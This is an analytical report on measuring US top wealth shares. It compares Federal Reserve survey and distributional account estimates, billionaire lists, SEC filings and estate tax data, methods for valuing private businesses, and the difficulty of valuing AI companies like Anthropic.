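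The timing of the interviews explains more. In the 2022 round, most interviews took place between May and December, and about a quarter in the first four months of 2023. If the 2025 round kept to a similar calendar, interviewers had spoken to most families by the end of 2025. The survey would then have missed most of the rise in the top 1%'s share in the DFA, from 31.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 32.5% in the second quarter of 2026. But Bloomberg Government had already described the 31.7% share as the highest since the Second World War, after three years of strong stock market gains. So the DFA also show concentration rising between 2022 and 2025, which the interview dates don't explain.

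That earlier rise is also an extrapolation. When the Fed released the 32.5% figure, the latest survey in its model was from 2022, so the estimate was 15 quarters beyond the last direct evidence of who owned what. The Fed measured a rise in the value of American companies, and its model allocated the gains according to past patterns, so the DFA did not directly measure an increase in the top 1%'s share.

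It is also unclear whether "little changed" describes the top 1%. The Fed's survey reports often judge inequality by comparing the median with the mean. Aladangady and colleagues wrote that the wealth distribution had narrowed between 2019 and 2022 because median net worth had risen 37% and the mean only 23%, and the 2025 report applies similar reasoning to income. If the top 1% gain at the expense of the next 9%, neither the median nor the mean changes. Calculating top shares from the Fed's public interview data would be a better test.

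Some survey numbers that news outlets cited as signs of rising inequality are not much help either. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the median net worth of "the richest one-tenth" rose 31% to $3.6 million. Bureaucracy Times makes clear that this group is the tenth of families with the highest usual income. The tenth with the most wealth already had a median of $3.8 million in 2022.

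Bureaucracy Times emphasizes that median net worth in the poorest quarter of families fell 56%, from $3,800 to $1,700. That loss matters to those families, but it barely changes the share of wealth held by the richest. If every family in that quarter had lost $2,100, the total loss would have been about $70 billion, or 0.04% of household wealth.

The outlet has better evidence for its claim that the Fed's headline 2% rise in median net worth may be noise. The rise was $4,800, and the standard error of the change was about $10,400.

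The two sources probably conflict less than the headlines suggest. A rise of about one point between 2022 and 2025 would be within both the survey's sampling error and the usual error of the DFA's model. Some rise seems more likely than none, because share prices went up a lot and the richest tenth of households held 88% of corporate shares in 2020. The new survey also offers weak evidence of a rise. Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, reports that the median holding among families who own shares directly rose 83% to $30,000, while the proportion of families who own any fell. That could partly be because families with small holdings sold all their shares, which would raise the median for those who remained.

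### Why income inequality fell

The slight fall in income inequality in the survey is consistent with the DFA, which measure wealth, not income. The income comparison starts from 2021, a year of record capital gains, and the detailed figures show how much the result depends on a few people.

Mean income fell 14% in the top tenth and 6% overall, but the overall drop would have been only 1% without the top 1%, according to Bureaucracy Times. The top 1% received 22% of income in the 2022 survey. If both figures are based on the same ranking of families by income, the top 1%'s share must have dropped to around 17% in the 2025 survey.

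This big drop followed an unusual increase. In the previous survey, mean income in the top tenth was up 22%, and the share of families reporting higher income than usual was the largest on record. The Fed says the latest narrowing reversed only part of the earlier widening.

Wealth could have grown despite this drop, because unrealized gains don't count as income. Owners of AI companies who sold shares in 2021 but not in 2024 would have a lower income in the later survey, even if the shares they kept had doubled in value.

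### What the next release could change

The Fed published the most recent survey, the 2022 SCF, on 18 October 2023 and re-estimated the DFA less than two months later, on 15 December, according to the announcements in the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* (2026). Until then, every figure after the third quarter of 2019 had been an extrapolation, including all the figures for the pandemic. The update replaced the extrapolations up to the third quarter of 2022 with interpolations between two surveys, and gave the Fed one more data point for estimating β.

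As of 5 December 2026, the Fed had not yet done the same with the 2025 survey. The DFA usually come out about 11 weeks after a quarter ends, so the figures for the third quarter of 2026 should appear around mid-December. If the Fed follows the 2023 timetable, that release will include the new survey.

The 32.5% could then change by a fair amount. Suppose the new survey implies that the top 1% held 30.7% in the third quarter of 2025, one percentage point less than the current DFA figure. The DFA extrapolates later quarters from the latest survey, so the whole correction would carry forward, and the mid-2026 figure would drop to about 31.5%. Estimates for the years between 2022 and 2025 would also fall, with larger revisions closer to 2025.

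The revised DFA could also show a rise even though the survey alone does not, because re-estimating the accounts adds up-to-date wealth for the *Forbes* 400, whom the survey excludes. This could happen if those families gained much more than other rich families between 2022 and 2025.

The Fed sometimes revises the accounts for other reasons. In June 2023, it removed indicators that were redundant or made the estimates too volatile, which lowered the estimated wealth of poorer groups in recent quarters. In March 2024, it corrected an error in how the 2022 survey distributed several assets, including shares, though the effect on net worth was modest. Revisions like these could erase a record that beats the previous high by a few tenths of a point.

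### Where shares in unlisted companies appear

On 18 June 2026, the Fed renamed the DFA's "Private businesses" asset category "Unincorporated businesses", without changing the numbers. The old name could mislead readers because many private businesses were never in that category. The DFA counts shares in a corporation as "corporate equities", whether or not the company is listed on a stock exchange.

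The SCF reports sort assets differently, so the same asset can appear under different headings in the two sources:

| Asset | Heading in the SCF reports | Heading in the DFA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in a listed company | Stocks | Corporate equities and mutual funds |
| Shares in an unlisted corporation | Business equity | Corporate equities and mutual funds |
| Stake in a partnership | Business equity | Unincorporated businesses |
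| House that the owner rents out | Other residential property | Unincorporated businesses |

About 60% of the wealth that the DFA used to classify as private businesses was real estate, such as rental property, when Batty and colleagues described the category. It was therefore a poor guide to fortunes made from AI start-ups.

The DFA put a founder's stake in an unlisted AI corporation in the same category as an office worker's index fund. The Fed adds listed and unlisted shares together and uses a single model to estimate each wealth group's holdings of the total. If unlisted AI companies made their owners rich while other share prices stayed flat, the DFA would show at most a rise in corporate equities. Until the next survey, the Fed would divide that rise among wealth groups like any other rise in share values.

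## Lists of the richest people and stock-ownership filings

The DFA and several capitalization series rely on the *Forbes* list for the largest fortunes, so any errors in the list carry over into those estimates.

*Forbes* has ranked the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982, and since 2019 it has also kept a daily list of all the billionaires it can find. Bloomberg started a rival daily index in March 2012 with 20 people, and Price (2012), in *Reference*, quotes the launch announcement.

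### What comes from filings and what journalists estimate

The firmest numbers on both lists come from documents that owners and companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC):

- Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed US company must report the stake on Form 13D or 13G.
- Each year, a listed company must state on Form 14A how many of its shares its directors and top executives own, however few.
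- Directors, executives and owners of more than 10% must report their trades on Form 4.

Multiplying the number of shares by the share price gives the value of the stake. But some large stakes do not have to be disclosed. Jensen Huang owns less than 5% of Nvidia, and his stake is public only because he is the chief executive. An early investor with 4% of a trillion-dollar company and no role in running it would have a $40 billion stake but would not have to file any of these forms. The filings also do not show where owners reinvest the money from shares they sell, and they do not cover unlisted companies.

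Journalists estimate the value of everything else. Raub, Johnson and Newcomb explain in *A Comparison of Wealth Estimates for America's Wealthiest Decedents Using Tax Data* that *Forbes* interviews employees, competitors, lawyers and ex-spouses, and reads court documents. To value a private company, it estimates the company's revenue or profit and multiplies that by the ratio of price to revenue or profit at similar listed companies. If *Forbes* thinks a company earns $200 million and its listed rivals trade at 15 to 25 times their profits, the company could be worth between $3 billion and $5 billion, and the profit estimate may also be wrong.

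*Forbes* also has to decide who each fortune belongs to. If it can trace a family's wealth back to one person, it lists the whole amount under that person's name with the note "& family", and it usually assigns a trust's assets to whoever set it up. Bloomberg similarly treats all billionaire fortunes as family fortunes, according to the copy of its methodology in Slope of Hope's *View*. Bloomberg also rates its confidence in each estimate, and gives the top rating to estimates for people who hold most of their wealth in listed companies.

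*How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) reports that private businesses made up 58% of the wealth of the 400 richest Americans in 2018–2020. The share was 50% for the richest 100 and 74% for the next 300, so wealth estimates further down the list depend more on journalists' judgement of what private businesses are worth.

### California's billionaires

Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, used the daily *Forbes* list to add up the wealth of every billionaire living in California. They corrected some of the list's addresses. *Forbes* listed Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, as a Californian until January 2026, although he had declared Florida his home in 2023. Removing him lowered the total at the start of 2026 by $245 billion, or 11%. To keep the series consistent, they also excluded him from earlier years.

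| Date | Billionaires | Total wealth ($ billion) | Part in reported public stock | Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2022 | 175 | 843 | 47% | 209 |
| End of 2023 | 187 | 1,157 | 58% | 399 |
| End of 2024 | 197 | 1,570 | 64% | 625 |
| End of 2025 | 240 | 2,055 | 65% | 882 |
| 1 July 2026 | 250 | 2,307 | 60% | 948 |

The total rose 144% in three years, to about $2.06 trillion. Four founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang of Nvidia, held 43% of it at the end of 2025. Their combined wealth had risen 322% from $209 billion at the end of 2022. The paper's table gives that starting date and its abstract places the rise in 2023–2025, but one sentence in the paper mistakenly dates the $209 billion to the end of 2019.

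These growth rates are correct, but they are high partly because they start just after a sharp fall in wealth. California's billionaires had $1,212 billion at the end of 2021 and lost 30% of it during 2022. From the end of 2021, their wealth rose by about 70% in four years. The total also rises by the entire fortune of anyone who passes $1 billion, not just by what they gained that year.

The 322% figure is also hard to compare with a top share, because Boll and colleagues chose the four people who are richest now, whereas a top share compares whoever was richest at each date. A group chosen for being richest at the end of a period is likely to show fast growth. Huang's Nvidia stake, for example, was worth only $2.9 billion at the start of 2019. Without these four, the wealth of California's billionaires rose 85%, about the same as the 88% rise for all US billionaires.

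Most of the growth up to 2025 is well measured. Reported public stock accounted for more than three-quarters of the increase, and Boll and colleagues checked the *Forbes* share counts for the four founders against the filings. In the first half of 2026, total wealth grew by another $252 billion, but the share in reported public stock fell from 65% to 60%, so about four-fifths of the increase was in other assets, mainly stakes in private companies. Rising prices for unlisted AI companies are a likely reason, since investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. The lists may therefore be getting less reliable as more AI wealth appears on them.

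The filings also show that little of this wealth appears on tax returns. Between the start of 2019 and the end of 2025, the four founders' stakes in their companies grew by $723 billion. The founders realized $11.8 billion of capital gains, 1.6% of that increase, and received $4 billion in dividends. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Page and Brin sold no Alphabet shares and received no Alphabet dividends, so capitalization would have missed their stakes, as it missed Warren Buffett's stake in Berkshire Hathaway.

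Even so, the effect on national top shares is small. The $1.2 trillion that California's billionaires gained in three years is about 0.7% of US household wealth.

Saez gave unpaid advice on the design and likely revenue of Proposition 40, a ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of California's billionaires. Voters rejected it in November 2026. According to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), opponents raised roughly ten times as much as supporters, and Brin alone gave more than $100 million. LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that the union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028. Saez's role is a better reason for caution about the paper's revenue forecast than about its wealth totals. The forecast depends on how many billionaires would leave or avoid the tax, while other researchers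 can check the totals against *Forbes* and the filings.

### Matching the *Forbes* 400 to tax returns

Balkir and colleagues used names, dates of birth and home states to find the tax returns of 98% of the people on the *Forbes* 400 in 2010–2020. They wanted to know what tax rates these people paid, but their data also allow a rough test of how *Forbes* values private companies.

In 2019, the matched group's private businesses earned about $86 billion for their owners, a yield of 5.0% on *Forbes*'s estimate of the businesses' value. The yield on the group's listed shares was about the same. If *Forbes* had valued private businesses at twice as much per dollar of earnings as the stock market values listed ones, their yield would have been half that of the listed shares.

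This is encouraging, but the test has two weaknesses. *Forbes* starts from the prices of listed companies, so the two yields should be similar as long as *Forbes* gets profits about right. Part of the $86 billion is also an estimate, because Balkir and colleagues calculated profits at private C-corporations by multiplying dividends by 13.5, the average ratio of profits to dividends at the companies they could link to their owners.

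They concluded that the top 400 paid 24% of their income in tax in 2018–2020, compared with 30% for the whole population. David Splinter objected that *Forbes* fortunes are often spread across several tax returns (his summary appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay*). If *Forbes* credits a father with $10 billion but his children own half of it, comparing the father's taxes with the income from all $10 billion makes his tax rate look too low.

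According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours low taxes, Splinter's corrections raise the top 400's tax rate to 38%. Splitting up family fortunes adds 8 percentage points, removing income he thinks the study counts twice adds 3, and including state and local taxes that seem to be missing from the data adds another 3. He also lowers the rate for the whole population to 25%, mainly by counting government benefits as income.

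The dispute about double counting concerns capital gains. Balkir and colleagues assign owners their share of company profits, including profits that the company keeps. Retained profits tend to raise the share price, so counting the whole gain when an owner sells would count those profits again. They therefore include only half of realized gains, which they defend by noting that retained profits explain just 14% of the rise in the share prices of the group's listed companies. Splinter leaves out the gains that retained profits don't explain. A reasonable argument for this is that a share price can rise because investors expect future profits, which will count as the owners' income when the company earns them. The dispute is about income, so it doesn't affect the *Forbes* wealth figures.

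The objection about families does affect estimates of the top 400's wealth. McBride reports in *US Effective Tax Rates Remain Highly Progressive, Despite Some Economists' Claims* that Splinter thinks the study overstates their wealth as well as their income. If taxes stay the same, a tax rate of 32% instead of 24% implies that income is a quarter lower. Balkir and colleagues estimate that the top 0.0002%, roughly the top 400, held 0.9% of household wealth in 1982 and 4.1% in 2025. If their wealth were also a quarter lower, the 2025 share would be about 3.1%.

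How *Forbes* divides up families hardly matters for broader groups. Six relatives who split $10 billion equally have about $1.7 billion each, so all of them are still far inside the top 0.1%. The problem may also be shrinking, because large AI fortunes mostly belong to living founders, and *Forbes* counts only what the four Californians and their wives own, including through trusts. If founders are replacing old dynasties on the list, the early figures are more inflated than the recent ones, and the top 400's share has risen by more than the list implies.

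### What the rich leave when they die

Estate tax returns are another check, because they list what a person owned and owed at death. Raub and colleagues, who worked at the Internal Revenue Service, found the returns of 376 people who had appeared on the *Forbes* 400 since 1982. For the 181 who were on the list in the year they died or the year before, they compared the *Forbes* estimate of wealth with the one from the tax return.

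On average, the net worth on the tax return was half the *Forbes* figure. In total, the estates were worth about 44% of what *Forbes* had estimated, but 15.5% of them were worth more than their *Forbes* estimates.

Two differences in definition explain some of the gap. *Forbes* credits married people with assets they own jointly with a spouse, while the estate return includes only the dead person's part. Tax law also allows executors to discount a partial stake in a business because it is hard to sell, sometimes by 50% or more. Among returns filed since 2004, adding back the discounts raised the average ratio from 0.47 to 0.54, and adding jointly owned assets raised it to 0.58.

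Debts that *Forbes* doesn't know about could explain more of the gap, but they are probably not the main reason for it. Balkir and colleagues found that the gross estates of single people on the list, which are valued before subtracting debts, came to only 39% of their *Forbes* wealth. Single people also have no spouse who could own the rest. Debt seems unimportant for the four California founders too, who pledged just $3.1 billion of shares as collateral for loans between 2019 and 2025. Bloomberg has the same difficulty with unknown debts, and McIntyre (2012), in *Bloomberg's Meaningless Billionaire Index*, criticized it for making no assumptions about personal debt.

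Balkir and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects the many ways to undervalue assets for the estate tax, which is plausible because heirs pay less if the executor reports a low value. Trusts probably contribute too. Raub and colleagues found that most of the wealth *Forbes* attributed to some people belonged to trusts that continued after their death, so their estates did not have to file a return. *Forbes* may also have overvalued some businesses, but the comparison cannot separate this from tax avoidance. The estate values are best treated as a lower bound.

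Concentration rose substantially even at the lower bound. If *Forbes* had overstated fortunes twofold in every year, the share of the top 0.0002% would have risen from about 0.45% in 1982 to 2.05% in 2025. The share would still have more than quadrupled, but the increase would have been 1.6 percentage points instead of 3.2.

The estates are also a poor guide to AI founders. The people in the comparison died at about 79 on average, and many had decades to plan for the estate tax. Among the quarter of estates with the highest values relative to *Forbes*, listed shares made up just over half of the assets, which suggests that the two sources agree better when assets have a market price. The four California founders hold 97% of their wealth in listed shares of their own companies.

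### People who are not on the lists

Raub and colleagues also found 26 people who died rich enough for the *Forbes* 400 but had never appeared on it. About half were apparently left off because *Forbes* had assigned the family's wealth to someone else. A few of the others had made their money from creative work, which is hard to value until someone sells the rights.

A possible recent example is Steuart Walton, an heir to the Walmart fortune. Leaked tax data show that his income averaged $252 million a year between 2013 and 2018, probably mostly from dividends, but *Forbes* did not list him among the 400, according to *A Welcome New Twist on America's Tax Future*. If *Forbes* counted his shares as a relative's, the family's total could still be right.

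Smaller billionaires are easier to miss entirely. Boll and colleagues estimated how many are missing in California by using a regularity called the Pareto distribution, which fits the top of most wealth distributions well. Under this distribution, the average wealth of everyone above a threshold w is a fixed multiple of it:

average wealth above w = b × w

On the *Forbes* list for California, b (the average wealth of people above a threshold, divided by that threshold) is close to 4.5 for thresholds above $4.5 billion, but almost 9 at a threshold of $1 billion. If b is the same at every threshold, the $1 billion figure is too high because *Forbes* has missed some people with $1 billion to $4.5 billion. Bringing it down to 4.5 would require 617 billionaires instead of the 249 that *Forbes* listed in April 2026. The extra 368 would have about $615 billion between them, equal to 28% of the total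 listed wealth.

Nobody has identified these 368 people, and the real distribution may not follow the formula that closely. But early employees of unlisted AI companies could easily be among them, because their fortunes may be just over $1 billion and no SEC filing has to name them. Adding all the missing billionaires would barely change the top 400's share, since most of them would not be rich enough to be in that group.

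## Valuing ordinary private businesses

A car dealer or a partner in a medical practice can be in the top 1% but have far less wealth than anyone on the *Forbes* list, and no journalist estimates what their firms are worth. Together, these firms make up a large part of the wealth at the top. Smith and colleagues estimate that the top 1% own two-thirds of the wealth in pass-through businesses, whose profits go onto their owners' personal tax returns. These businesses are sole proprietorships, partnerships and S-corporations (companies that choose this tax treatment).

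Nobody knows the total value of private businesses very well. According to Smith and colleagues, owners in the Survey of Consumer Finances report about twice as much pass-through business wealth as the Federal Reserve's Financial Accounts show, a gap of about 60% of a year's national income.

### What goes into each method

**The owner's estimate.** SCF interviewers ask families who help run a firm what their share is worth, and also ask about the firm's sales, income and employees. The owner knows the firm better than anyone but may never have tried to sell it.

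**Book value** is what the firm's assets cost, minus depreciation and debts. It usually leaves out assets such as reputation and customer relationships, which can be most of what a buyer pays for. Norway uses book value for unlisted shares in its wealth tax, and *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation* (2026) says it is often 50% or less of market value. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) uses about 40% for a typical holding company, and the book values are also about 20 months out of date.

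Researchers can value private firms as *Forbes* does, using multiples, which are ratios of market value to sales, profit or assets, from listed firms in the same industry. This works if the private firms resemble the listed ones, which are usually much larger. *The Value of Private Business in the United States* (Campbell and Robbins, 2022) instead takes multiples from about 40,000 sales of private businesses. Businesses that are sold are larger than the average private business, and construction and property firms are underrepresented among them, so the paper adjusts for size, industry and legal form. Estimates also depend on which average is used, since the mean, median and other averages of the same multiples can differ by a factor of two for S-corporations in manufacturing.

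Capitalizing profit means estimating a firm's value by dividing its profit by a rate of return. Using one average rate works badly for private firms, because returns vary widely between industries. Smith and colleagues put the average for S-corporations at 10.5%, with 0.4% in real estate and 34.1% in law. Property companies deduct a lot of depreciation, so one worth $10 million might report a profit of only $40,000. At the average return, its estimated value would be about $380,000. The same method overvalues law firms, whose profits come mostly from the lawyers' own work.

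**Estate tax values.** Executors usually have an appraiser's help, but, as with the *Forbes* 400, a low figure saves the heirs tax.

### One firm valued several ways

Suppose a car dealership has $10 million of sales, $1 million of profit, $3 million of assets and, for simplicity, no debt or depreciation. Smith and colleagues give multiples for listed car dealers in 2016 of 0.3 for sales, 0.56 for assets and 6.36 for profit before interest and depreciation.

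| Method | Calculation | Value ($ million) | With 10% discount | With 30% discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book value | Assets, no debt | 3.0 | not applied | not applied |
| Sales multiple | 0.3 × 10 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Asset multiple | 0.56 × 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Profit multiple, all profit | 6.36 × 1 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Profit multiple, a quarter of profit | 6.36 × 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
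| Capitalized profit | 1 ÷ 10.5% | 9.5 | already included | already included |

Even without disagreement over the discount, the highest value is six times the lowest. One reason is that this dealership is unusually profitable, which raises the values based on profit but not the one based on sales. The asset multiple is probably too low here, because it compares the value of listed dealers' shares with all their assets, including those bought with borrowed money.

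Smith and colleagues average the values based on sales, assets and profit, counting only a quarter of profit for most firms, and then subtract 10%. That gives $1.9 million for this dealership. For all dealerships that were S-corporations in 2016, it gives $102 billion, or about $3 million each, which they say is in line with how the industry values dealerships. Averaging makes a large error less likely, and it gives some value to firms that report losses. But if one of the three values is right, averaging it with two wrong ones makes the estimate worse.

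### The discount for shares that are hard to sell

In Campbell and Robbins's data, private businesses took more than 200 days to sell on average, while listed shares sell in seconds, so a buyer should want a lower price for a private business.

How much lower is unclear. Smith and colleagues get their 10% from 167 acquisitions of private firms between 1984 and 2019. Campbell and Robbins cite other studies that mostly find 20–40%. Studies that compare what investors paid for a company's shares before it went public with the price at its stock market launch generally find discounts of 18% to 59%, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An Internal Revenue Service guide to these discounts has at least nine approaches in its table of contents, which appears in Tax Notes' *IRS Releases Job Aid on Discounts for Lack of Marketability*.

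These studies don't all measure the same thing. The price of a whole company includes the value of controlling it. Companies that go public have usually done well, so part of the rise in their price before listing reflects growth rather than the end of a discount.

The choice of discount can affect an estate's reported value more than the valuation of the business does. Suppose the dealership is worth $6.4 million and the owner leaves a 30% stake, worth $1.9 million before any discount. The executor reports about $1.6 million with an 18% discount and about $0.8 million with a 59% discount. Discounts can also reduce measured wealth when the company hasn't changed. If a father divides his company among five children and each applies a discount for holding a small stake, the family's measured wealth falls.

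### How much of the profit is the owner's pay?

Suppose a dentist owns a practice that makes $400,000 a year, and she pays herself no salary. If she sold it, the new owner would have to hire a dentist for, say, $300,000 a year. The practice is therefore worth a multiple of the remaining $100,000, not of the full $400,000.

Tax returns don't separate owners' pay for their work from the return on the business, and owners often have a tax reason to take their pay as profit. Smith and colleagues count 25% of profit as a return on the business for firms with annual profit below $50 million, and 100% for firms above that. This cut-off is crude, because the profit-based part of a firm's valuation roughly quadruples when its profit rises from $49 million to $51 million. According to Bricker and colleagues, Saez and Zucman also use 25% for small firms but about 75% for large ones.

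How much business income is counted as owners' pay decides whether owners in the SCF seem to value their firms too low or too high. In the 2016 survey, private businesses' income was 16.2% of their reported value, compared with 5.5% for listed companies, which makes the private firms look heavily undervalued. After Bricker and colleagues removed owners' pay, the private firms' figure was 6.7% with Saez and Zucman's split. With the 25% rule it was only 3.7%, which makes the firms look overvalued.

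In *Sweat Equity in U.S. Private Business*, Bhandari and McGrattan (2021) value what owners build up with their own time and spending, such as client lists. They estimate that this "sweat equity" is worth 1.2 times GDP, about as much as the fixed assets that private businesses use. A typical owner could pass on only 26% of it through sale or inheritance.

The other 74% is valuable to the owner, but it probably shouldn't count as wealth if wealth means market value. A surgeon's skill doesn't count as wealth when a hospital employs her, so it would be odd to count it when she opens her own practice.

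Sale prices avoid this problem because buyers have already allowed for the owner leaving. In 2017, S-corporations sold for 6.3 times their profit before interest, tax and depreciation, while listed companies traded at 13.6 times. If only a 10% discount and the owner's labour explain the gap, buyers treated about 51% of this profit as a return on the business (6.3 ÷ (13.6 × 0.9)). With a 40% discount, the share would be 77%. Private firms may also be riskier or grow more slowly, which would raise these percentages. So a 25% share looks low for the average S-corporation that sells, though firms that depend entirely on their owner may rarely find a buyer.

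### How the Financial Accounts value private companies

The Fed can't observe sale prices for most firms, so it uses different methods for different legal forms:

- For S-corporations, it starts with book value and applies the ratio of market value to book value at listed companies in the same broad sector. It then subtracts a discount.
- For private C-corporations, it uses the *Forbes* list of the largest private companies. Campbell and Robbins point out that this covers 500 firms out of more than 1.5 million.
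- For partnerships and sole proprietorships, it uses market values for real estate but mostly the cost of replacing other assets, such as equipment. Smith and colleagues say that it left out financial partnerships altogether.

Economists at the Fed told Smith and colleagues that the totals are probably too low. Book value is a particularly poor starting point for service firms with few physical assets, and many S-corporations are such firms.

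Campbell and Robbins tested the Fed's approach on businesses whose sale prices they knew. They grouped the businesses by industry, legal form and year. In the middle half of the groups, the Fed approach's errors ranged from −33% to +35%, while their own method's errors ranged from −19% to +24%. Their method had an advantage because its multiples came from the same database as the sale prices.

One estimate puts the value of all private businesses, excluding most real estate, at $15.5 trillion in 2017, compared with $6.8 trillion in the Financial Accounts. Most of the gap is in partnerships, valued at $8.3 trillion against $0.7 trillion. The S-corporation values, $4.7 trillion and $4.0 trillion, are close given how different the methods are.

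The partnership figure is somewhat suspect because it rises 36% in one year, to $11.3 trillion in 2018. The total also depends on details of the method. It fell from $17.9 trillion in a July 2022 draft to $15.5 trillion in the August draft. The August draft gives larger firms more weight when averaging multiples, which may explain much of the change.

Using the August total raises the top 1%'s share of wealth in 2017 from 34.9% to 38.9%, and the top 0.1%'s from 18.2% to 21.2%. The 4-point rise for the top 1% looks a bit large. Smith and colleagues' figures imply that total household wealth was a little under $80 trillion in 2016. Adding $8.7 trillion to that, with 61.5% going to the top 1%, raises their share by about 2.6 points. Some business owners would also move into the top 1% once their firms were valued more highly, but this would have to account for the remaining 1.4 points.

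### Do owners in the survey get it right?

*What Do Survey Data Tell Us about US Businesses?* (Bhandari, Birinci and colleagues, 2020) compares owners' survey answers with tax records, brokered sales and listed companies' filings, and finds errors large enough to matter for research on wealth inequality. It argues that owners in the SCF overstate their income and undervalue their firms.

Bricker and colleagues, who work at the Fed, replied that the comparison used too narrow a definition of income. Owners in the SCF report their firm's "total pre-tax net income", which can include interest, rent and capital gains as well as ordinary profit. With a broader definition, the tax totals usually fall within or close to the survey's margin of error. But this result also depends on correcting the tax data for income that owners hide from the tax authorities, and that correction roughly doubles the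 profits of sole proprietors and partnerships. Sales are a cleaner test because they need no such correction, and total pass-through sales in the tax data are always within the survey's margin of error.

Campbell and Robbins found much the same pattern for S-corporations. On average, owners in the SCF reported 93% of the sales in the tax data but 203% of the net income, before any correction for hidden income. In 2018, these owners valued their firms at 5.5 times net income, while the sale data implied 8.7 times. The high income and the low multiple offset each other, so the survey's total value for all private businesses is close to the total based on sale prices.

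The total also hides differences between types of business:

| Value as a multiple of sales, 2018 | Owners in the SCF | Actual business sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sole proprietorships | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| S-corporations | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Partnerships | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Sole proprietors seem to overvalue their firms, while other owners seem to undervalue theirs. The sole proprietorships in the sale data were also much smaller, selling for about $350,000 on average, compared with $4 million for S-corporations. If these multiples are right, the SCF overstates the business wealth of people with small firms and understates that of people with large ones, so it understates top shares.

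Smith and colleagues, by contrast, think owners in the SCF overvalue their firms. They found that businesses owned by the top 0.1% were valued on average at 2.5 times sales, compared with 1.8 times for listed companies. Part of the disagreement may come from how each side averages. A few firms with high values and hardly any sales can greatly raise an average of individual ratios, but they barely affect total value divided by total sales. Smith and colleagues also point out that the survey includes so few very rich business owners that its data are consistent with a wide range of totals, and this objection is harder to answer.

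### Level or trend?

A constant undervaluation of private firms would mainly affect the level of top shares. The error may be roughly constant over long periods. Bricker, Moore and Volz (2021), in *Private business wealth and rates of return in the U.S.*, found that owners' valuations and the value of listed companies rose together between 1989 and 2019.

The values of listed and private companies can diverge a lot during a boom. Between the 1995 and 1998 surveys, the value of listed companies rose by 28.8% a year, but the value that owners put on private firms rose by only 10.5% a year, according to Bricker and colleagues. Campbell and Robbins found a similar pattern in sale prices, with multiples for S-corporations and partnerships rising less than those of listed companies in the dot-com boom. Applying listed companies' multiples to private firms would therefore have exaggerated their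 gains.

The same thing could be happening now. The Federal Reserve's *All Domestic Sectors; Closely Held Corporate Equities; Liability, Level* shows the value of closely held corporations rising 45%, from $8.2 trillion at the end of 2022 to $11.9 trillion at the end of 2025. If investors bid up listed software companies because of AI, the Fed's method also raises the estimated value of S-corporations in the same broad sector, including small firms that AI may be hurting. If only half of the 45% rise was real and the top 1% own about 60% of these companies, the error would add about 0.3 percentage points to their share of all wealth. That is small compared with the uncertainty about the level of their share, but it is nearly a third of the one-point changes that make headlines.

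Book values can distort the trend even more. *Robust Estimation of Private Business Wealth* (Toussaint, 2024) linked Dutch companies to their owners and estimated market values from the part of profits that moved with each firm's capital stock. The uncorrected data show private business wealth rising from €200 billion in 2008 to about €450 billion a decade later. The corrected figures are almost €150 billion higher at the start but about the same at the end, so more than half of the apparent growth was an error. Toussaint thinks the likely cause is that savers moved money into their companies when deposit rates fell, because the Dutch tax on savings did not apply there. The correction raises the top 1%'s share of wealth by 3 to 5 percentage points.

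AI could create a new error of this kind by changing how much of a firm's profit depends on its owner. If software took over much of an accountant's work, more of her firm's profit would continue after a sale, so the firm would be worth more even if its profit stayed the same. A method that always counts 25% of profit would miss that increase.

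## Valuing shares in AI companies

Appraisers can value a car dealership from its sales, assets or profit because many similar dealerships have changed hands. Almost no other company resembles Anthropic or OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, and their accounts are a poor guide to what a buyer would pay for them.

### Why profit, assets and sales are poor guides

Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*) and another $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Estimating the company's value by dividing its earnings by a rate of return would therefore give a negative number, yet investors valued it at $965 billion in May.

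Most of the 2026 loss also has little to do with how the business is doing. Amazon had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. When the shares rise in value, Anthropic owes more and records the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the roughly $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 to these notes, and points out that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those months.

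Valuing AI companies by their assets doesn't help much either. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so this method would mostly measure cash.

Sales are positive, but they are growing so fast that a valuation based on a multiple of sales depends heavily on the period used. Stan gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026. In May, Anthropic (2026) put its run-rate revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, at more than $47 billion. At ten times sales, the company would be worth $46 billion using 2025 revenue, $324 billion using twice the revenue from the first half of 2026, and more than $470 billion using the run rate. The right multiple is also unknown.

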